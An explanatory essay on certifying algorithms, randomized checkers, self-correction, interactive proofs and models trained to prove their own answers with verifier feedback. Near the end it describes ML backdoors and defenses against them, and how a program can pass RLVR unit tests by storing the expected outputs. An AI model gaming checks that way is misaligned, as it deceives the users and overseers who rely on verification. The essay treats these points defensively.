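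Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, give the example of a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible, with at most one per client. Anyone can see whether a proposed list follows the rules, but not whether a longer list exists. In the simplest case, the certificate is a set of marked clients such that every permitted couple includes at least one of them. Each date then uses up at least one marked client, so there cannot be more dates than marked clients. If the list has as many dates as there are marked clients, no list can be longer. (Sometimes no set of marked clients is small enough. With three clients who could all date one another, only one date is possible, but any such set has at least two members. The full certificate has extra labels for odd-sized groups like this one.)

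When the checker accepts, the user knows that this answer is correct but learns nothing about the program's other answers. When it rejects, the answer may still be correct and only the certificate wrong, but the user should not rely on the answer.

### The LEDA planarity test

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted certificates after a bug in LEDA, their library of graph and geometry programs. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that tests whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any links crossing. The program followed an algorithm by Hopcroft and Tarjan that was known to be correct, and it had passed tests on a few networks. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network that the program had called "not planar", along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the bug. According to Mehlhorn, Neumann and Schmidt, in *Certifying 3-Edge-Connectivity*,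 the bug had gone unnoticed through two years of intensive use.

The program implemented a correct algorithm incorrectly. When it answered "planar", it also returned a way to draw the network, but it gave no evidence for "not planar", so users had to trust that answer. Its replacement returns a certificate for either answer.

For "planar", the certificate lists the links at each point in their counterclockwise order around it. The checker doesn't have to draw anything. It follows the links from point to point, always leaving by the next link in the list, and counts the closed loops that this produces. In a drawing without crossings, these loops are the boundaries of the regions, including the region outside the network. For a connected network with n points, m links and f loops, the lists describe such a drawing exactly when

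n + f = m + 2.

For example, four points that are all joined to one another have six links. The correct lists produce four loops, and 4 + 4 = 6 + 2. Incorrect lists produce fewer loops, so the checker rejects them.

For "not planar", the certificate identifies one of two small networks inside the larger one. One has five points, all linked to one another. The other has two groups of three points, with every point in one group linked to every point in the other. In the larger network, these links may pass through other points. Kuratowski proved that every non-planar network contains one of the two, but users only need to know that neither can be drawn without crossings. For example, drawn without crossings, five points with all ten links would form 10 + 2 − 5 = 7 regions. But every region has at least three links on its boundary, and each link borders at most two regions, so ten links can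 form at most six regions.

Mehlhorn and Näher first found this certificate by going through the links and deleting each one whose removal left the network non-planar. One of the two small networks was left at the end. This method was slow for large networks, and they later developed a faster one.

Checking these certificates would have exposed the bug the first time the program wrongly returned "not planar", because a planar network contains neither of the small networks, so no certificate could have passed. The checkers are also much shorter than the program. McConnell and colleagues count 900 lines of code for the planarity program, 35 for the checker of "planar" answers and 95 for the checker of "not planar" answers.

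### How a checker can accept a wrong answer

A short checker can still contain a mistake. Alkassar and colleagues point out that a published version of LEDA's checker for the dating problem never tested whether the list gave each client at most one date. Suppose the permitted couples are Ann and Ben, Ben and Cat, and Cat and Dan. Marking Ben and Cat covers all three couples, so two dates is the maximum. A list that pairs Ben with both Ann and Cat also has two dates, so the faulty checker would accept it. In the slides for his talk *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn recalls that until 2011 he answered the question "who checks the checker?" by saying that checkers are simple. Mehlhorn says formal verification, in which a computer confirms a proof that the checker is correct, revealed that one of LEDA's checkers was incomplete.

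The checker may also test only part of the specification. If a program should sort the list 3, 1, 2 but returns 1, 1, 1, a checker that tests only whether the output is in order will accept the wrong answer. The checker must also confirm that the output has the same elements as the input, and it needs its own copy of the input in case the program has altered it.

A certificate may also be valid only if the input meets some condition. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it. If the number isn't there, two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger, serve as a certificate. Suppose a program uses binary search to look for 5 in the unsorted list 3, 8, 5. It checks 8, then 3, and returns "not found", with 3 and 8 as the certificate. They are neighbours, and 5 is between them in size, but 5 is in the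 list. The certificate proves only that the answer is correct or the list was not sorted. Checking that the whole list is sorted would take much longer than the search.

### Checking a product with random numbers

Some checks, such as casting out nines, don't need a certificate. McConnell and colleagues trace this test for multiplication back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. To test 123 × 456 = 56,088, one adds up the digits of each number until a single digit is left, which gives 6, 6 and 9. Since 6 × 6 = 36 also reduces to 9, the product passes. The wrong answer 56,808 also passes, because it has the same digits. The test misses every error that is a multiple of 9. If errors were random, it would catch about eight in nine of them, but it misses every error made by a program that swaps digits.

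A checker that makes random choices can have a guaranteed chance of catching any wrong product. Instead of dividing by 9, it picks one of the 25 primes below 100 at random and compares remainders after division by that prime. It misses an error only if the prime divides the difference between the wrong product and the right one. Here the difference is 720, and the only primes that divide it are 2, 3 and 5, so the checker misses the error with probability 3/25. No number below a million has more than seven different prime factors, so the checker misses any error smaller than a million with probability at most 7/25.

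In 1977 Freivalds published a similar check for matrix products. Computing the product of two n × n matrices A and B by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. Given a matrix C that may or may not equal AB, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Br, multiply the result by A, and separately compute Cr.
3. Accept if A(Br) = Cr, and otherwise reject.

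The check takes only about 3n² multiplications because the checker never multiplies two matrices. If C is correct, the two results are always equal, so the checker accepts.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns C with 51 in place of 50. Each of the four possible vectors has probability 1/4.

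| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The checker catches the error half the time, and it does at least this well on any wrong product. Let D = AB − C. The checker accepts only if Dr is zero. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry d in some position j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes that row's result by d, so the result is zero for at most one of the two values. The checker therefore rejects with probability at least 1/2.

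With 20 independent vectors, the probability of missing a wrong product is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product again.

The checker must choose its vectors after it receives C. If whoever supplies C knew that the vector would be (1, 0), they could put anything in the second column. Because computers round many numbers, A(Br) and Cr can differ slightly even when the product is as accurate as the computer allows. The checker has to tolerate these small differences, so it misses errors below the tolerance.

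### The probability that an accepted answer is wrong

After a product passes 20 trials, it is tempting to conclude that it has less than a one in a million chance of being wrong. But as in the earlier example of an unusual question, that chance depends on the program's error rate on this input, e, as well as on the soundness error, s. If the checker accepts each wrong answer with probability s and always accepts correct ones, then by Bayes' rule

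Pr( wrong | accepted ) = e s / ( e s + 1 − e ).

| Program's error rate on this input | After 1 trial (s = 1/2) | After 7 trials (s = 1/128) | After 20 trials (s ≈ 1/1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.09% | 0.00001% |
| 82% | 69% | 3.4% | 0.0004% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 89% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More trials reduce the risk in every row except the last, and good average accuracy doesn't rule out that last risk for any one input.

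Even in the last row, someone who asks once and gives up if the checker rejects after 20 trials will accept a wrong answer at most one time in a million.

Asking again after a rejection weakens this guarantee. After up to k attempts, the probability that Bob has accepted a wrong answer can be as high as about k × s. If the program is always wrong on his input and he runs only one trial per answer, he will accept a wrong answer after two attempts on average. With 20 trials per answer, the risk is at most 0.1% even after 1,000 attempts. A long run of rejections also suggests that the program usually fails on this input, so Bob should want more trials before he trusts the next answer.

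None of this applies to checks that use no randomness, such as substituting 42 into the equation or verifying a planarity certificate. For these checks, s is zero, so if the checker is correct, every answer it accepts is right.

### Correcting a program that is usually right

A checker can reject a wrong answer but can't replace it with the right one. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that for some functions, a user can get the right answer on an input where a program always fails, as long as the program is right on most other inputs. For these functions, high average accuracy does lead to a correct answer on every input.

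The simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. For example, let f multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. Sums and differences wrap around at 100, so 60 + 70 = 30 and 15 − 80 = 35. Suppose a program P for computing f is wrong on the inputs 0 to 9 and right on the other 90, which makes it 90% accurate.

A user who cannot get f(5) by running P on 5 can instead pick a random number r from 0 to 99 and calculate P(5 + r) − P(r) modulo 100. If r is 40, then P(45) = 15 and P(40) = 80, and 15 − 80 is 35 modulo 100, which is the correct value of f(5).

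In general, let ε be P's error rate on uniformly random inputs, and fix any x.

1. Since r is uniformly random, P(r) is wrong with probability ε.
2. As r runs through all 100 values, x + r also takes each value exactly once. So x + r is uniformly random too, and P(x + r) is wrong with probability ε.
3. The probability that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 2ε. This holds even though r and x + r are related.
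4. If both are right, P(x + r) − P(r) = f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x).

Therefore, for every x,

Pr( P(x + r) − P(r) ≠ f(x) ) ≤ 2ε, over the draw of r.

This guarantee holds for every input, although it follows from average accuracy. With ε = 10%, each draw is wrong with probability at most 20%, whichever x the user chooses. On some inputs, a single draw can be less reliable than P itself. For example, P is always right on 50, but if r is from 0 to 9 or from 50 to 59, which happens 20% of the time, the draw for x = 50 uses an input on which P fails.

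A majority vote reduces the error. If the user makes 25 independent draws and takes the most common result, the vote can be wrong only if at least 13 draws are wrong. The probability of this is at most

Σ C(25, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8²⁵⁻ʲ ≈ 0.00037, summing from j = 13 to 25,

or about 1 in 2,700. This takes 50 runs of P. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such votes, k draws have an error of at most exp(−0.18k), so 77 draws are enough to get below one in a million.

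This vote gives P different random inputs in each draw, unlike a vote among repeated answers to the same question, so a systematic mistake on x does not affect every answer.

The method needs P's average error ε on uniformly random inputs to be below 25%, so that 2ε stays below one half. If P scored 90% only on the inputs that people usually submit, it could be wrong on nearly all the others, and the random draws would mostly land on those. With ε = 10%, on average at least 20 of the 25 draws should agree, so a result that wins with only 13 votes suggests that P is less accurate than the user assumed.

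But a clear majority doesn't prove that the assumption holds. If P multiplied by 8 instead of 7, all 25 draws would give 40 for f(5). Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore combined self-correction with self-testing, in which a program estimates how often P is wrong. One test checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for random x and y. If this rarely fails, P agrees with some linear function on most inputs. A second test checks whether that function is f by testing whether P(x + 1) − P(x) is usually f(1), which is 7 here. The program that multiplies by 8 always passes the first test and always fails the second.

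### Which problems allow cheap checks or corrections

For some problems, confirming a solution takes less work than finding one. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for shortest paths, maximum flows and most other problems in an introductory algorithms course. For a system of linear equations, the certificate is a solution or, if there is none, a way of combining the equations into a contradiction. For x + y = 2 and x + y = 3, subtracting the first from the second gives 0 = 1.

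Researchers can take a long time to find a suitable kind of certificate. Neumann, Rizkallah and Schmidt report in *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* that fast methods of testing whether a network stays connected after losing any two of its points had existed for decades before researchers found an equally fast one that proves its answers. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can return certificates without becoming much slower, but their construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct, and someone with such a proof would have little need for certificates.

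Self-correction requires a way to compute the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs, a property called random self-reducibility. Linear functions have it, and Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, extended the approach to polynomials. For a quadratic function,

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

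If the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 3, each of the three inputs on the right is uniformly random, so a program that is wrong on 10% of inputs gives a wrong result on at most 30% of draws. Matrix multiplication also has the property, because the user can write AB as a sum of four products of random matrices. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* gives checkers and correctors for matrix products, inverses, determinants and ranks. They finish sooner than any program that computes the answer when many steps run in parallel.

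NP-complete problems are harder to check and probably impossible to correct in this way. A "yes" answer to one of these problems has a short certificate, but nobody knows a fast way to find the answer. For example, if the problem is whether a logical formula can be satisfied, the certificate for "yes" is a choice of true and false values that satisfies it. The usual certificate for "no" is a step-by-step derivation of a contradiction, which can be exponentially long. If "no" answers always had short certificates too, the classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most theorists believe they are different. It is not known whether NP-complete problems have checkers in Blum and Kannan's sense.

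Some cases are still manageable. Applegate and colleagues certified that a tour of 85,900 cities was the shortest possible. They divided all possible tours into groups and proved that no group contained a tour shorter than the one already found.

The evidence against self-correctors for NP-complete problems comes from Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* (1993) and Bogdanov and Trevisan's *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2006). Feigenbaum and Fortnow covered a more restricted kind of self-corrector. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that if an NP-complete problem had a self-corrector that chose all its questions in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes of increasingly hard problems, and most theorists believe that every level contains problems that the levels below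 do not. Bogdanov and Trevisan's result applies to average accuracy over any distribution from which a program can efficiently draw inputs. But nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, and the result doesn't cover self-correctors that use earlier answers to choose later questions.

Even a very hard problem can have a self-corrector. The permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs, is at least as hard to compute as any NP-complete problem. Lipton showed in 1991 that it has a self-corrector, because it is a polynomial in the matrix's entries. For a 20 × 20 matrix, each draw takes 21 questions, so the program's average error has to be below about 2.4%.

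### Checkers and correctors for learned models

Checkers work well with learned models when the task has an exact specification. In 2022 Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind used a neural network called AlphaTensor to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. It found a method for 4 × 4 matrices with entries modulo 2 that needs 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best known at the time. A program can confirm that the method works for all such matrices just by expanding it and comparing 4,096 numbers with their correct values, regardless of how often the network proposed other methods that failed.

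Checkers that query the program again are less suitable, because Blum and Kannan's guarantee that a correct answer will pass applies only if P is right on every input, which is rarely true of a learned model. Suppose a model correctly answers that two networks are not isomorphic, and has a 90% chance of being right on each of the checker's follow-up questions, independently. It passes all 20 rounds with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, so the checker usually rejects the correct answer. The checker could fix this by asking 100 questions and accepting if at least 75 answers match the coin. A model with 90% accuracy on these questions would nearly always pass, and if the networks were isomorphic, the chance of passing would still be below one in a million.

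Researchers have also applied self-correction to learned models, at least in theory. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses it against backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model fail on inputs chosen by an attacker. The paper's methods can remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor, using only the model's outputs. But the methods assume that the ground truth is close to a function with a suitable structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial.

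This assumption is the main obstacle to wider use. A developer usually trains a model because nobody has a formula for the ground truth, and without one it is hard to tell whether an identity such as f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) holds. No such identity is known for medical diagnoses or bail decisions. Arithmetic has suitable identities, but a language model is probably less accurate on random long numbers than on the short ones people usually ask about. Self-correction could therefore replace an easy question with several hard ones, and a calculator would be a better choice.

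## Training a model to prove its own answers

Many checkers need a certificate along with the answer, and a model trained only to answer questions does not supply one. Suppose Bob asks for the greatest common divisor of two large numbers and the model answers 42. He can divide both numbers by 42 to confirm that it is a common divisor, but this doesn't show that it is the greatest one.

Amit and colleagues propose training the model to supply the missing proof along with its answer, and call the result a self-proving model. The proof can be a single certificate, as in a certifying algorithm, or a series of answers to a verifier's questions. They first posted their paper in 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025).

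### How an interactive proof works

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, a verifier questions a prover for a fixed number of rounds, then accepts or rejects the claimed output. The verifier may choose its questions at random and base them on earlier answers.

Blum and Kannan's check that two networks are not isomorphic is an interactive proof in which the program is the prover. The verifier's coin toss has to stay secret, because a prover that knew it could always give the matching answer. *State of the Art Report* (2023) distinguishes such private-coin proofs from public-coin proofs, in which the prover sees the verifier's random choices.

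The sumcheck protocol is a public-coin proof that a long sum has a claimed value. Let g(a, b) = 1 + 2a + 3ab, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of g where a and b are each 0 or 1 add up to 11. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101.

1. The prover adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) and sends the resulting formula, 2 + 7a.
2. The verifier checks that the formula's values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 11, which they do (2 + 9). It then picks a random number for a, say 10, and computes 2 + 70 = 72.
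3. The prover sends the formula for g(10, b), which is 21 + 30b.
4. The verifier checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to 72 (21 + 51). It picks a random b, say 5, and computes 21 + 150 = 171, which is 70 modulo 101.
5. The verifier computes g(10, 5) directly, also gets 70, and accepts.

A prover that claimed the sum was 12 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 2 + 8a. Two different linear formulas agree on at most one of the 101 possible values of a. Unless the verifier picks that value, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. The verifier's own calculation of g exposes that claim at the end, unless the prover gets lucky in that round. The soundness error is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%. This works only if the prover has to send each formula before it learns the next random number.

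The verifier could just as easily add up four terms itself. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, but the verifier still needs only 30 rounds and one value of g. If g is linear in each variable and the prime is about 2.1 billion, the soundness error is about 1 in 70 million. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives computer-checked proofs of the protocol's security properties, so users don't have to rely on an informal argument like the one above.

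Interactive proofs exist for far more problems than are known to have short certificates. Shamir proved that every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. But the honest prover may need an infeasible amount of computing time, so no trained model could play its part. In a doubly efficient interactive proof, the honest prover, like the verifier, runs in polynomial time. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum constructed such proofs in 2008 for a large class of computations that can be split into many parallel parts. Their verifier's running time is almost proportional to the length of the input. In 2016 Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum did the same, with a constant number of rounds, for polynomial-time computations that use little memory.

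### What makes a model self-proving

The verifier's soundness holds for every input, but the model's success at convincing it is an average, which Amit and colleagues call verifiability:

β = Pr( the verifier accepts ), over the draw of x from μ, the model's sampling and the verifier's coin flips.

A model with high verifiability must also have high average accuracy. The verifier accepts either a right answer or a wrong one, so

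β = Pr( accepted and right ) + Pr( accepted and wrong ).

The first term is at most the model's average accuracy. The second is at most the soundness error, s. Therefore

average accuracy ≥ β − s.

If the verifier accepts 96% of the time and has a soundness error of 1%, the model is right on at least 95% of inputs. High accuracy doesn't imply a high acceptance rate, because a model can be right on every input and still be unable to prove any of its answers.

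In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 900 are routine and 100 are unusual. Suppose the model can prove all its right answers to the routine questions and none of its answers to the unusual ones, and the verifier has a soundness error of zero. The model's verifiability is 88.2%. When Bob asks the 200 questions he cannot solve himself, the verifier accepts only 98 answers, or 49%, but all 98 are right. Harder questions reduce the number of answers Bob can use without making the accepted ones less reliable.

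The definition extends to answers that only need to be close to correct. Amit and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a given number, where a user might accept an error within some limit. The verifier must then reject any answer outside the limit with probability at least 1 − s, and β − s is a lower bound on the share of answers within the limit.

### A proof for the greatest common divisor

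Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For two positive integers x₁ and x₂, the model outputs a positive integer y and two coefficients z₁ and z₂, which can be negative. The verifier accepts if both of these conditions hold:

- z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ = y
- y divides x₁ and x₂.

For 212 and 159, the correct answer is 53 and the coefficients 1 and −1 prove it.

| Claim | Coefficients | Sum | Divides both numbers? | Result |
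|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1 and −1 | 212 − 159 = 53 | yes, 4 × 53 and 3 × 53 | accept |
| 106 | 2 and −2 | 424 − 318 = 106 | divides 212 but not 159 | reject |
| 1 | any | always a multiple of 53, so never 1 | yes | reject |

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples. If y is such a sum, the greatest common divisor must divide it, so y cannot be too small. If y also divides both numbers, it cannot be too large. An answer that meets both conditions is therefore right with certainty, and s is zero. (Without the requirement that y be positive, −53 would pass with the coefficients −1 and 1.)

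The verifier does two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. A program can find the coefficients with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. For 212 and 159, the algorithm takes only two divisions, so checking the proof saves no work. But the number of divisions grows for longer numbers, reaching 18 for 6,765 and 4,181.

### Transcript Learning

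One way to train a self-proving model is to show it many successful proofs. Amit and colleagues call this Transcript Learning. A transcript is a record of everything the prover and verifier send each other.

1. Draw an input x from the input distribution.
2. Run an honest prover with the verifier and save the transcript, which contains the correct answer, each question and each reply.
3. For each token (a short piece of text, or here a digit or sign) that the prover sent, compute the probability that the model would have produced it, given everything before it.
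4. Adjust the model's parameters to make those tokens more likely. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the product of all these probabilities, which is the model's chance of reproducing the prover's side exactly.
5. Repeat with new inputs, and at the end average the parameters from all the steps.

The model learns to produce the prover's messages but not the verifier's questions, which will come from the verifier when someone uses the model.

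On average, each step increases the agreement, A, which is the probability that the model reproduces an honest transcript word for word. The verifier accepts any such transcript, so A is never greater than the verifiability. A can be much smaller, because there may be other valid proofs. For 212 and 159, the coefficients 4 and −5 also work (848 − 795 = 53), but they don't count as agreement if the honest prover sent 1 and −1.

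If no honest prover is fast enough to supply transcripts, a developer can sometimes start from the proof and construct a question to go with it. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where cryptographers sometimes need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard, but it is easy to multiply some primes together, add one, and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43, which is prime. However, questions made this way may differ from those users ask, and the model may learn patterns that come from the construction.

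Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε under these assumptions:

- The agreement A is a concave function of the model's parameters, so training cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best.
- The gradient of the log-probability of each token has length at most L, so a small change in the parameters has a limited effect.
- Some setting of the parameters, at a distance of less than B from zero, achieves an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
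- The prover sends at most C tokens in total.

The number of transcripts needed is then

N ≥ 4C²B²L² / ε².

Halving the length of the proof cuts the number of transcripts by three quarters, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

Concavity is the least realistic assumption, and Amit and colleagues acknowledge that it generally fails for neural networks. It cannot hold for all parameter values unless A is constant, because any other concave function eventually falls below zero in some direction, and a probability cannot be negative. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing why short proofs are easier to learn. The requirement of near-perfect agreement is also strict. If the honest prover chose at random between two equally good proofs, no model could agree with it more than half the time.

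### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) does not need an honest prover. The model produces its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts.

1. Draw an input x and let the model output an answer y.
2. Run the verifier to generate each question, and let the model reply.
3. If the verifier accepts, adjust the parameters to make every token that the model produced in this exchange more likely. If it rejects, change nothing.

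The average adjustment points in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. If the model finds the coefficients 4 and −5 for 212 and 159, training reinforces them just as it would 1 and −1. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the verifier can check the proof without it.

In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), a model that almost never produces a valid proof has almost nothing to learn from. If the verifier accepts one attempt in a million, a developer has to generate about a million attempts for each useful one. Amit and colleagues therefore start with Transcript Learning and switch to RLVF once the model can prove some of its answers. They do not prove that RLVF converges.

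### Annotated transcripts

A short proof is easy to check but can be hard to produce in one go. Amit and colleagues therefore also trained models on annotated transcripts, which include some of the working. For 46 and 39, the extended Euclidean algorithm goes through these steps:

| Step | Number to divide | Quotient | Coefficient of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
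| 4 | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Result | 1 | | −11 |

The proof is the pair of coefficients −11 and 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. With a cutoff of three, the training example contains the answer 1, then the first three rows of the table, then the coefficients. When someone uses the model, a simple program removes the working and passes only the answer and the coefficients to the verifier, so mistakes in the working don't matter unless they lead to a wrong proof.

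### How often the trained models proved their answers

Amit and colleagues used a very small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with 6.3 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on pairs of integers up to 10,000, drawn so that numbers between 1 and 10 came up about as often as numbers between 1,000 and 10,000. They tested each model on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

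This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the share of answers that were correct but unproved is the share that were correct minus the share with accepted proofs. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Correct | Proof accepted | Correct but unproved | Correct among rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs | 99.8% | not applicable |
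| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% | 97% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% | 95% |
| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% | 65% |

The model trained with annotated transcripts got 14 of the 1,000 answers wrong, compared with 2 for the model that only gave answers. But the verifier rejected all 14, while a user of the more accurate model could not have known which 2 were wrong. The verifier also rejected 26 correct answers, so a rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, even for the best of these models.

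Showing more steps in the training examples led the verifier to accept more proofs. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the examples showed, so they were not just carrying out the Euclidean algorithm line by line. At every cutoff on the number of steps shown, the share of answers the verifier accepted was higher than the share of pairs the algorithm could finish in that many steps.

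The evidence for RLVF is weaker. The paper's main table implies that it raised verifiability from 60.3% to 78.3%, but the text gives an improvement from 40% to 79.3%, and a figure caption gives a starting point of 48%. By these accounts, the final model proved 78% to 79% of its answers, but the gain could be anywhere from 18 to 39 percentage points. There was only one run, which took more than a month on a single graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for each run with annotated transcripts.

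The experiment also leaves out most of what makes interactive proofs powerful. The proof was a single message, with no questions from the verifier, and an ordinary program could have computed both the answer and the proof. The experiment shows that a small network can learn to prove nearly all its answers on an easy task, but it doesn't show that models can learn long interactive proofs.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

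Since 2024, developers have improved language models at mathematics and programming with a similar method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, a program checks the output, and the model receives a fixed reward if the output passes and nothing otherwise. *Tülu 3* (2024) named the method, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to Tülu 3 and DeepSeekMath.

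Amit and colleagues claim that RLVR implements RLVF and adds only a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Tülu 3 instead describes RLVR as a simpler form of earlier methods that trained models on their own successful reasoning or on the results of running their code. Paradise, a co-author of the self-proving paper, uses the more cautious heading "RLVF adoption (sort of)" in lecture slides (*Self-Proving Models*, 2026).

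The claim is right about the learning rule. Both methods make outputs more likely if they pass an automatic check, but the checks can be very different. In RLVF, the verifier receives the question, the answer and the model's proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward in RLVR as verify(y, y*), where a program compares the model's answer y with the correct answer y*. This works only on questions whose answers the developer already has. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison for questions about images.

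Suppose a developer trains a model in this way on 10,000 algebra questions with known answers, and its benchmark accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Bob then asks his own question and the model answers 42. He cannot run the developer's check because it needs the correct answer, which he doesn't have. The training has improved average accuracy, but Bob has no proof that 42 is correct and no bound on the error for his question.

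Other RLVR checks don't need a known answer, and users can run some of them too. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists several kinds, which give users different amounts of information.

| Check used for the reward | Can a user run it on a new question? | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | no | nothing, because the user cannot run it |
| Overlap with a labelled region of an image | no | nothing, because the user cannot run it |
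| Unit tests for code | yes, if someone has written tests | the program is right on the tested inputs |
| Required format or length | yes | the output meets that requirement, but its content may be wrong |
| Proof checker such as Lean | yes, given a formal statement of the claim | the formal statement is true |

A check that works well in training may not be a sound verifier, as unit tests show. If a function has 20 tests, a program that stores the 20 expected outputs passes every time and can be wrong on all other inputs. Soundness has to hold for every wrong program, so as a verifier of the whole program, these tests have a soundness error of 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mentions this kind of exploitation as the remaining way RLVR can fail.

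RLVR's success with large models is evidence that a pass-or-fail signal is enough to train them. It is evidence for self-proving models only when the check takes a proof as input, has a small soundness error and remains available to the user.

### What Bob has to do

To benefit from a self-proving model, Bob must run the verifier himself, on a computer he trusts and with his own copy of the question. Suppose he asked about 212 and 159, but the model proved a claim about 212 and 195. A verifier that used the model's copy of the numbers would accept a correct answer to the wrong question. When the proof has several rounds, he must also make sure the answer can't change once the verifier starts choosing its random questions.

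If the verifier rejects, Bob can ask again. This helps only if the model can sometimes prove its answer to his question, and its average verifiability doesn't show whether it can. Since soundness holds for every prover, Bob could also have a different model or an ordinary program prove the first model's answer.

A mistake in the verifier is more dangerous than one in the model, because it can let wrong answers pass. A sudden rise in accepted answers after RLVF could signal this, since training reinforces any output that exploits the mistake. Testing the verifier on answers known to be wrong may reveal the mistake, but only a proof of soundness covers every case.

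### Tasks without a ready-made verifier

Each verifier works for only one ground truth, and someone has to design it and prove it sound. Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each task. They describe a single model that can satisfy many verifiers as a goal for future work. Training can't help if nobody can state exactly what makes an answer correct, as with most medical diagnoses.

This is the main difference from work in which the verifier is a trained model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that completeness and soundness do not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model.

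*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends exact verification to some computations that consult an outside source of information, such as a person or a database, which the paper calls an oracle. The goal is for the verifier to consult the oracle far less often than the full computation would. This is impossible in general, because the result may depend on every one of the oracle's answers. A prover could then falsify any single answer, so the verifier would have to check them all.

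Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 human judgements and ε is 1%. A prover who wants to change the result has to falsify more than 100 judgements. If the verifier picks 500 at random and asks a person about each, the chance of missing all the false ones is at most about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. In the full protocol, the prover also has to show that it asked the oracle the right questions and calculated the result correctly from the answers. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends checksums that prevent it from changing those answers afterwards.

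Robustness is a natural assumption for an opinion poll but not for every task. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, which is impractical for people to check in full. If one bad passage in 1,000 makes the contract unacceptable, a single judgement can change the result, so the computation is not robust. Asking three people about each passage and taking the majority would help little, because two false answers about the same passage, out of 3,000 answers in total, could still change the result.

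Chen and colleagues also cover oracles that can be described by a low-degree polynomial, for which the verifier needs only one query. Some of their protocols, including this one, are secure only against provers with limited computing power. The results are theoretical, and nobody has yet trained a model to act as the prover.

### Large language models as provers

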